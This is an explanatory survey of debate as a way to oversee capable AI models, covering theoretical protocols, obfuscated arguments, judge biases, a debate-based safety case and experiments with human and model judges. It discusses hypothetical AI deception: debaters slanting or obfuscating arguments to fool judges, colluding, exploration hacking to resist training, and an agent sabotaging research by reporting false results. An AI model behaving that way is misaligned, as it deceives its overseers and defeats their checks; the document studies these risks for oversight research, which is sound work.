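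Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two debaters saw a handwritten digit and each revealed three pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier. Given six random pixels instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The honest debater won much more often when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance. It won 88.9% of games under that rule, but 74.4% when the dishonest debater made no commitment and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

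When debaters alternate, the last speaker can respond to everything without being answered. In the digit game without a commitment, the honest debater won 67.4% of games when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier research suggested that judges favour the second speaker. This treats the sides equally, but each debater's final statement goes unanswered. Irving and colleagues also suggest running each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time.

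**Rival or critic.** The second debater can defend another answer or just criticise the first. A critic is better suited to a long piece of work that has no obvious rival. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one model writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the writer defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer then disputes a step that uses a software library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the installed version is different, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the program.

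### Finding one false step in 1,000

Suppose Alice claims there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000. Her argument has 1,000 steps, one for each number, and its only error is counting 851, which is 23 × 37, as prime. The judge can add and can check one number, but has no time to check them all.

Alice has to state how many of her claimed 169 primes are in each half of the range. The true total is 168, so at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob names a half whose count is wrong. Alice then splits that half, and Bob names a quarter whose count is wrong.

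| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 169 | 168 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 74 | 73 |
| 751 to 1,000 | 37 | 36 |
| 751 to 875 | 19 | 18 |
| … | … | … |
| 851 | 1 | 0 |

After about ten exchanges only 851 is left, and the judge checks it by multiplying 23 by 37. An argument with a million steps would take about twenty exchanges. If Alice had claimed 168 and split it correctly, Bob could not have named a range with a wrong count. Alice therefore does best by giving the true total. Irving and colleagues use the same argument for ranges that are far too large for anyone to count in full.

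The judge never sees evidence about most of the other 999 numbers. A judge who accepts a total of 168 is trusting that Bob would have found any error.

### What the complexity result covers

Irving and colleagues also proved a general version of this argument. Their judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, which could take astronomically long. For any problem in PSPACE, a perfectly played debate gives the right answer with a suitable polynomial-time judge.

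The proof relies on a standard way of writing such problems. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes one reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a statement that no reply can refute?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", which gives

there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ such that … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = yes.

Here *q* is the question, Alice chooses *x*₀ and *x*₂, Bob chooses *x*₁, and *H* is the judge's verdict. Formulas of this kind with a polynomial number of turns can express every problem in PSPACE.

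Anyone who relies on the theorem in practice has to assume that:

- the debaters have enough computing power to play perfectly (the theorem gives them an unlimited amount);
- training finds this perfect play and doesn't drift away from it;
- the debaters compete and don't cooperate to fool the judge;
- the question breaks down into steps that the judge can check; and
- the judge checks those steps without error.

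Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. Even with perfect debaters, many ordinary questions wouldn't meet the last two conditions. An argument about the causes of a war may combine twenty pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack any overstatement. If a debate can't settle a question, they would have the judge reward a debater who successfully argues that nobody can answer it confidently.

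### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he could count the primes in each half. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates in which the opponent can't check a claim this way. They had people debate, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could build an argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

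Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem using a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims the number is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob can tell that at least one of these claims is false, but not which.

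If Bob has to guess the false half ten times in a row, Bob catches the error in about one debate in 1,000, and Alice wins the rest. Training would then reward the false claim. The judge can't reject every argument that Bob says has a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

#### Limiting the work that honesty requires

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. They also handle computations with random steps. Under the original rules, Alice could choose the supposedly random outcomes so that each looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

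In return, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. For the program in the earlier example, they must document how and why every piece of code works, so that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. The debaters can't establish a claim if its full argument would be too long to write.

#### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate avoids writing everything out by changing Bob's task. Bob, the estimator, only has to judge how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show where Bob's estimates are wrong. The moves are:

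1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward for matching an answer drawn at random using Bob's probability.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it. Alice also states whether Bob's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
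4. A program draws one of these combinations at random using Bob's probabilities and works out whether it makes the main claim true. Alice then receives the reward below, and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the main claim.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

The reward in step 4 is

weight × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability).

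The result is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if false. The direction is +1 if Alice called Bob's probability too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. The weight grows each round, so that an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

Suppose Alice gives five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the original rules, Bob would have to name the false one and fail four times out of five. Here he can give each subclaim an 80% probability and specify that exactly one is false. This is consistent with a zero probability for the main claim, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate for it is only 20 points too low. If Alice repeats this with that subclaim, Bob's error shrinks to at most 4 points.

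Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can defend against any strategy of Alice's without needing much more computing power than she has. The bound on the computing power he needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

#### The stability condition

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one that doesn't depend too precisely on its parts. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

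probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*,

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority, so *ρ* is 4. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps is much more fragile. If one randomly chosen step is always wrong, each step has only a 0.1% chance of error but the proof always fails. Taken all at once, the proof therefore has a *ρ* of 1,000.

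The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice has only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest having debaters supply proofs that a program such as Lean can check.

The theorem warrants some caution because the first version contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 revision includes the correction. The guarantee also concerns average rewards across many questions, so it doesn't show that the winner of a particular debate is right.

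### When models were trained to play it

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), a paper for an AAAI symposium, tested prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning. Alice and Bob both started as a Llama model with 1 billion weights and debated answers to questions about long passages. Stronger models replaced the human in the last round. The theory's assumptions failed as follows.

| Assumption | What happened |
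|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are accurate | Their error fluctuated throughout training without consistent improvement |
| Alice's subclaims settle the claim they came from | Subclaims drifted away from that claim |
| Each debater learns the best response to the other | Alice's behaviour hardly changed, and its rewards stayed negative or near zero |
| The final judgement is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

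In a sample debate with a model of 3 billion weights, Bob's probabilities were all near 50%, even though Bob had the passage. A model of 8 billion weights did no better.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are structural and don't just reflect the models' size. Their experiment can't establish this, because all the models were small, the debates were shallow, and no test included deliberately obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that rewarding the right behaviour isn't enough when a model can't yet produce it. Training on ordinary debates about mathematics has gone better, although Carro and colleagues note that those debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

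### Judges who keep making the same mistake

The theorems mostly assume that the human judge answers correctly. Random mistakes do limited harm because they tend to cancel out over many debates. But if judges consistently fall for one kind of bad argument, training rewards debaters for using it. This is called judge hacking, and it is a realistic worry. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved human judges towards whichever side used them.

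#### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Irving proposed a rule for cases where judges make few errors but nobody knows which answers are wrong. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may overrule the judge's answers to a small share *ε* of all questions. If *ε* is 1%, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors on 1% of questions. An argument that rests on one surprising judgement would probably fail, while one with many separate lines of support might survive. The list of overruled questions would be too long to write down, so a saved copy of Bob decides whether to overrule each one. The program resets the copy every time to keep its decisions consistent.

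It is hard to decide what the 1% should be a share of. People may be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards the remaining 1%. Measuring *ε* is also hard when nobody has the correct answers. According to a comment on the post, all the judgements relevant to one claim may be a tiny share of all questions. Bob could then overrule every one of them, and Alice would lose even when the claim is true.

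#### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges in 2018, and Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues developed the idea in 2026. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026), the abstract of a talk, describes debaters steering arguments towards a judge's blind spots and proposes human juries as a partial remedy. Juries help if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but if the jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

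If a misleading argument leaves each juror wrong more often than right, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely, just as adding models does in a vote among models. Debaters choose the arguments, so training would probably teach them to exploit the errors that most jurors share. A varied jury should therefore be more useful than a larger one whose members think alike.

### How much the judge has to read

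Even an accurate judge has limited time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Suppose the answer comes from a computation with *s* simple logic gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, Alice's output for it and its two inputs, which takes at most

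log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

A computation with about a million gates needs 23 bits. Here Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob replies once, whereas in the halving example Alice writes little but the debaters exchange many messages.

They prove that for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge needs at least about log₂ of its length. These results again assume all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. The number of bits also doesn't measure effort, since checking a logic gate takes a moment but deciding whether a study supports a claim could take an hour.

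### What would have to hold before debate supports a claim of honesty

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need to show. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers. The argument has four premises:

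1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after the developer starts using the agent.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first premise could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids certain winning strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that would expose its own errors elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this but don't know how to rule it out.

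The second premise requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, stable arguments for most of the relevant questions, and human judges without large systematic errors. If a model predicts the human verdicts to save time, its predictions must also be accurate. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent a debater from defining a term differently in different subclaims. Each subclaim would then look right to a judge who sees only that one, but the conclusion would be false.

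To support the third premise, the developer would keep running debates about the agent's answers and actions while it is in use, and retrain it on the results. The fourth premise depends on where the agent works. In the sketch, it runs in a data centre with no outside connection, which the developer resets after each task. Further debates check the agent's final report before anyone uses it.

If the agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, about 10 will be wrong, and Buhl and colleagues assume those could be the most harmful ones available. The premise holds only if serious sabotage would take clearly more than 10 wrong actions, so it fails for an agent that could do unacceptable harm with one, however rarely it errs. Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques make the argument strong even for the restricted setting.

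## Whether debates lead judges to the right answer

The theory of judged debate assumes that debaters argue almost perfectly. Researchers have tested whether judges choose the right answer more often after reading a debate between people or ordinary language models. The debaters in these studies weren't trained on the verdicts. The effect on accuracy ranges from a gain of 28 percentage points to a loss of 25. Debate has helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Results have been more mixed when the judge had all the information but was less capable than the debaters, or already believed a wrong answer.

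### When the judge can't see the source

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, but the judge had to rely largely on the passages they quoted. The hidden text represented information that a more capable model has and its supervisor lacks.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate these questions for one turn, and then for two. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy. Debate did improve accuracy in later experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), who used skilled human debaters, and by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), who used language models.

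| | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael: human debaters, human judges | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan: model debaters, model judges | 48% (no help) | 76% |
| Khan: model debaters, human judges | 60% (no help) | 88% |

Debaters probably need some skill for debate to help judges, since Michael's team found no benefit when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. But Recchia and colleagues note that in Khan's consultancy experiments, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and therefore made more mistakes.

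Some of the gain from debate comes from the quotations. If a question asks why a character left home and a debater quotes the sentence that gives the reason, the judge hardly needs an argument. Kenton and colleagues tested this by letting some judges read the whole article. Judges given a debate did better than judges without the article, but not better than judges who had it. So a person who can read the source should probably do so, and use a debate when the source is too long to read or too hard to find.

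### When the judge sees everything but is less capable

People supervising a very capable model may be unable to follow its reasoning even when they have all the documents. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could see the article that the questions were about. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini Pro 1.5 did the arguing, and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one.

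Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But when the judge had all the information, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone, and only for judges that were weaker than the debaters but not too weak. Adding turns, worked examples or written reasoning by the judge made little difference. Stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy, though less than in earlier experiments.

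Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' training may have made debate less effective. Developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so weighing two opposing arguments is less familiar to the models. The researchers propose training judges for this task and running similar experiments with people.

### Why forcing a consultant to defend falsehoods flatters debate

Debate's advantage over consultancy depends partly on how researchers set up the consultant. Kenton and colleagues had it argue once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Let *c* be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, and *t* the probability that the judge accepts its argument. If the judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones, *t* is the same for both, and

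judge's accuracy = *c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*).

With *c* fixed at 50%, the judge is right half the time whatever *t* is. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right. The table compares the two setups for a consultant that chooses the right answer 80% of the time.

| Judge accepts the argument | Accuracy, assigned answers | Accuracy, consultant chooses |
|---|---|---|
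| 60% of the time | 50% | 56% |
| 80% of the time | 50% | 68% |
| Always | 50% | 80% |

Whether debate appears to improve judges' accuracy can depend on the baseline. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time after a debate and 50% of the time after assigned consultancy, but would be right 80% of the time if they simply believed a consultant that chose its own answer. Debate is then 20 points better than the first baseline and 10 points worse than the second.

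The assumption about *t* is realistic for some judges. In Kenton's open consultancies, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not.

Assigning answers produces as many arguments for wrong answers as for right ones, so an experiment can measure how judges respond to both. It also simulates a bad case, in which a model argues equally well for true and false answers. But in the everyday form of consultancy that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes, the chatbot chooses its own answer and may be right most of the time.

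#### Letting the debaters choose too

Kenton and colleagues also ran open debates, in which one debater defended its own answer and another argued against it. Judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when that answer was right, and much better when it was wrong.

Whether debate makes judges more accurate overall than consultancy does depends on how often the model chooses the right answer. Suppose that when the model chooses correctly, judges are right 90% of the time after consultancy and 85% after debate, and that when it chooses wrongly, they are right 10% of the time after consultancy and 40% after debate.

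| Model chooses correctly | Judges right after consultancy | Judges right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 66% | 71.5% |
| 90% of the time | 82% | 80.5% |

With these figures, debate raises overall accuracy only if the model is right less than about 86% of the time. The calculation is the same as for self-revision, because the opponent's objections correct some verdicts and make others wrong. A supervisor may still prefer debate for a more accurate model if a missed error does much more harm than a mistaken objection.

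Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with 192 people, separate from their study of research suggestions. Participants talked with GPT-4 about hard questions, 75% of which it had answered correctly. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. The arguments made participants more accurate when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but not overall.

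Even open consultancy may be too weak a baseline. Recchia and colleagues cite Fabien Roger's argument that researchers should first train the consultant to be convincing, since a model trained on judges' approval would learn to be convincing. Neither they nor Kenton's team trained the consultant this way, and both still found open consultancy hard to beat reliably.

### Five pairs of models, with and without a critic

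In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline, which makes their gains more convincing. A generator wrote a solution and defended it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. In the debates, a critic using the same model as the generator also read the solution and chose whether to argue for or against it. The judge always saw the full problem and the solution.

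The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. The solve rates in the table are how often each model solved the problems by itself. The gain is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy, in percentage points.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Solve rates | Gain |
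|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences aren't. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better under consultancy. The original prompt encouraged scepticism, which made the judge reject many correct solutions, according to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's account of the work for a general audience. They didn't try the simpler prompt on the ARC puzzles, so those gains may also depend on the wording.

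A judge's macro-F1 can rise even as its accuracy falls. Suppose 60% of solutions are right. A judge that approves every solution has an accuracy of 60% and a macro-F1 of 0.375, while one that guesses at random has an accuracy of 50% and a macro-F1 of about 0.49, which is about 12 points higher. A reader raised this kind of objection in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, but the breakdown of errors makes random guessing an unlikely explanation for the gains. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. Judges guessing at random would have rejected many more right solutions.

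#### The critic has to know more than the judge

Models are often better at checking solutions than at writing them. In all five pairings, the stronger model solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. This advantage didn't predict where debate would help, because the judge may be just as good at checking.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic-judge gap was a better predictor of which pairings improved. This gap is the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the problem and the solution. It was clearly positive in the three pairings that improved, about zero for the weaker Qwen pairing (0.7 points), and slightly negative for gpt-oss.

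In the successful pairings, judges' macro-F1 after reading the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the critic's verdict alone would have been about as accurate. A judge is still needed, mainly because a critic can't always be trusted. But these critics were free to say what they thought and had no reward for misleading anyone. A reader commented that the set-up was a "scaffolded grader", meaning an elaborate way to mark answers, and the team agreed that their form of debate isn't adversarial. The results are useful for checking answers with a cooperative critic, but they give little evidence about a critic that tries to deceive the judge.

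#### The judge has to check the objection

A good objection also helps only if the judge acts on it. Elasky and colleagues describe a programming problem that asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the generator's code only rejected requests where *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample cases and approved the code. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. That request is impossible because the smallest sum for three nodes is 5, but the code accepted it, so the judge rejected the solution.

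In the other example, the code worked for every *n* from 1 upwards but gave the wrong output for *n* = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table that appeared to check this case, but the table relied on a special rule for zero that wasn't in the code. The judge then rejected the correct objection with high confidence.

The team reviewed transcripts and recorded whether judges had worked through the problem themselves. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which they had.

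| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | One critique, no rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

When a critic was present, the two judges that didn't improve checked less and relied more on summarising what the debaters had written. Neither had a critic with a clear advantage. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from an equally able critic, or whether a superior critic would help a judge that never checks. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairings, general differences in ability could also explain the pattern.

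#### Rebuttals made no measurable difference

In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and their macro-F1 didn't differ significantly between the two. A single critique needs three model calls (answer, critique, verdict), while two rounds of speeches from both sides need about six.

On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic used more computing but still did worse than debate. The critic seems to help by giving the judge something specific to test. Later speeches may still be useful in training, which this experiment didn't cover.

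#### A check before use

These findings suggest a test that anyone can run before relying on a critic:

1. Collect answers of the kind that need checking, with known verdicts on whether each is right.
2. Have the judge mark each answer alone, and have the critic do the same.
3. Compare their macro-F1 scores. If the critic isn't clearly better, a debate is unlikely to help.
4. Show the judge the critic's objections and read some of its responses. Look for a calculation, a test case or a reference to the source that the judge worked through itself.

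Suppose the judge alone rejects 12 of 20 wrong answers and 8 of 80 right ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.75. The critic rejects 16 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones, for 0.875. The judge gains 12.5 points if it adopts all the critic's verdicts, but nothing if it repeats the objections and then gives the verdict it would have given anyway.

A test of debate has to use the same kind of material as the real work, because a critic that outperforms the judge on programming problems may have no advantage on medical claims. The test also needs known answers, which are hardest to get for the open-ended questions where people most want help. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on supervising capable models, gives the example of a long report on public policy whose readers don't understand the science behind it. Such a report has no answer key, although experts could mark some of its individual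 claims.

### When the judge already has an opinion

People usually have some view on a question already. In one study of claims about COVID-19 and climate change, people judged more accurately after debates than after consultancy, by 4 to 10 points. On COVID-19, debate's advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

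In October 2026, Carro and colleagues measured people's answers before and after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed is also likely to believe a false statement about how the United States regulated them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side.

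The study included 507 people across five experiments. Among those who judged alone and answered the same question before and after a debate, the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which would fit an increase from 38 to 53 people in a group of 92. McNemar's test, which compares how many people switched to the right answer with how many switched away from it, gives *p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests. In a consultancy group of about 80, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although participants became more confident.

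The debate group's gain is less secure than it looks, because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its 53 right answers out of 92 aren't clearly better than guessing. Another group read debates and then discussed them with each other. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, but the increase wasn't significant after correction. Together, the two results make a real benefit likely, but its size is uncertain.

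The consultancy result is close to the 50% that the formula above predicts, because the consultant argued for each statement in turn. Comparing debate with an open consultant would have been a harder test.

People who were more confident after a debate were also more likely to be right. Across the groups that judged alone or went on to discuss the debate, 61.3% of final individual judgements were right. Among judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of judgements reached that level. A team that can tolerate an error rate of one in four could accept those judgements and send the rest to an expert.

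#### Model judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models. The table shows how often the models were right when the researchers hadn't told them to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
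| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only the first and last changes are statistically significant. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. The paper's title says that weaker AI models don't correct their judgements through debate, but the results vary too much between models to support such a general claim.

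In other tests, the researchers gave the judge models a true or false general belief in their instructions, to imitate people with opinions. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4's answers further toward its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising its overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave good reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

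#### Several judges

Carro and colleagues also tested juries. When they combined people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (*p* = 0.028). An unweighted vote did nearly as well, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers formed these juries by reanalysing existing answers, so the results should be tested again with new participants. People did not become more accurate when they talked to each other after the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

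Expanding a panel of model judges from three to seven made no significant difference, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. As in consensus debate, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority whether or not it was right. Discussion did help panels of seven varied judges, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But these judges differed in both their underlying models and the personal backgrounds researchers assigned them, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

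### What reconciles the results

A large part of the difference comes from how much the judge already knows. The facts behind Carro's statements were probably in the models' training data, so most models could answer correctly without a debate. By the break-even formula, a judge that starts at 85% accuracy must correct its wrong answers at almost six times the rate at which it abandons right ones just to break even. A judge that starts at 41% gains even if it abandons right answers at a somewhat higher rate than it corrects wrong ones. Khan's model judges couldn't have read the hidden texts and started near 50%, so they had much more to gain.

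The debate also has to give the judge new information the judge can use. A verified quotation does this easily, and a counterexample to a piece of code does it if the judge works through it. When two copies of a capable model argue about a fact the judge already knows, the side defending the false statement may mostly introduce doubt.

This may also explain why the best results often come from judges that are weaker than the debaters but not extremely weak. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Claude Opus 4.5 in ability to learn from it, while small models such as Gemma couldn't evaluate its arguments. They consider this explanation tentative because they didn't directly vary the gap in ability. People don't fit it well, since they benefited even though they were presumably furthest from the debaters in ability. They may be better than small models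 at recognising a good argument about an unfamiliar subject.

How people and models compare as judges depends heavily on the question. In the study of COVID-19 and climate claims, people were right 70.1% of the time after debates, and GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time without an assigned persona. Giving it a persona with a person's background and beliefs raised its accuracy to 78.5%. On Carro's statements, most models were much more accurate than people before any debate. A model may score higher as a judge because it already knows about the subject, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that it will weigh arguments well when the facts are new to it.

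The form of the debate may also matter. In most of these experiments, debaters could argue largely as they liked within a word limit and did not have to break a claim down until a judge could check a single step. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of debate. In one alternative, models work together to identify exactly where they disagree and examine the evidence on that point. In one experiment, non-expert model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

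### When one side slants its arguments

Debaters in the experiments above could use any argument that seemed convincing, and nobody controlled how manipulative the arguments were. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of manipulation in October 2026 using four detective stories with known culprits. Two models argued over which of two suspects was guilty, and participants read the debate but not the story. In most debates, one side used one of four rhetorical techniques that make an argument more persuasive without making it better supported. That side was sometimes accusing the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect.

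Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Knowing which side slanted its arguments helped to predict the verdicts (likelihood-ratio test, *p* = 0.002). The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was significant alone, because each was based on only a fraction of the participants, so the study doesn't show which technique is most effective.

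Liu and colleagues first screened the debates on six language models, keeping a slanted version only if it moved at least one model towards the slanted side and moved none away. A typical attempt at manipulation might therefore have less effect. But the screened debates are a reasonable guide to judge hacking, where training similarly selects arguments that sway the judge.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, whereas earlier research suggested that judges favour the second speaker. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which the accuser spoke first may have been easier to solve.

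Recognising the slant may help people resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased.

Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Directing judges' attention to such evidence may be a more practical remedy, but the gain might be smaller than this difference because more careful readers may have been more likely to mention the evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before they choose a winner.

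## Training models by having them debate

In most of the experiments above, the debaters had not been trained to win, but researchers have also trained language models to debate, as Irving and colleagues originally intended. Kenton and colleagues would keep only the generator's first answer after training, so the judge's verdicts serve just as rewards. The main danger is that a weak judge rewards the wrong things.

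### The training loop

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published their experiment in August 2026. The training works as follows:

1. A model acting as the generator reasons privately about a question, then writes a solution for the judge to read.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique.
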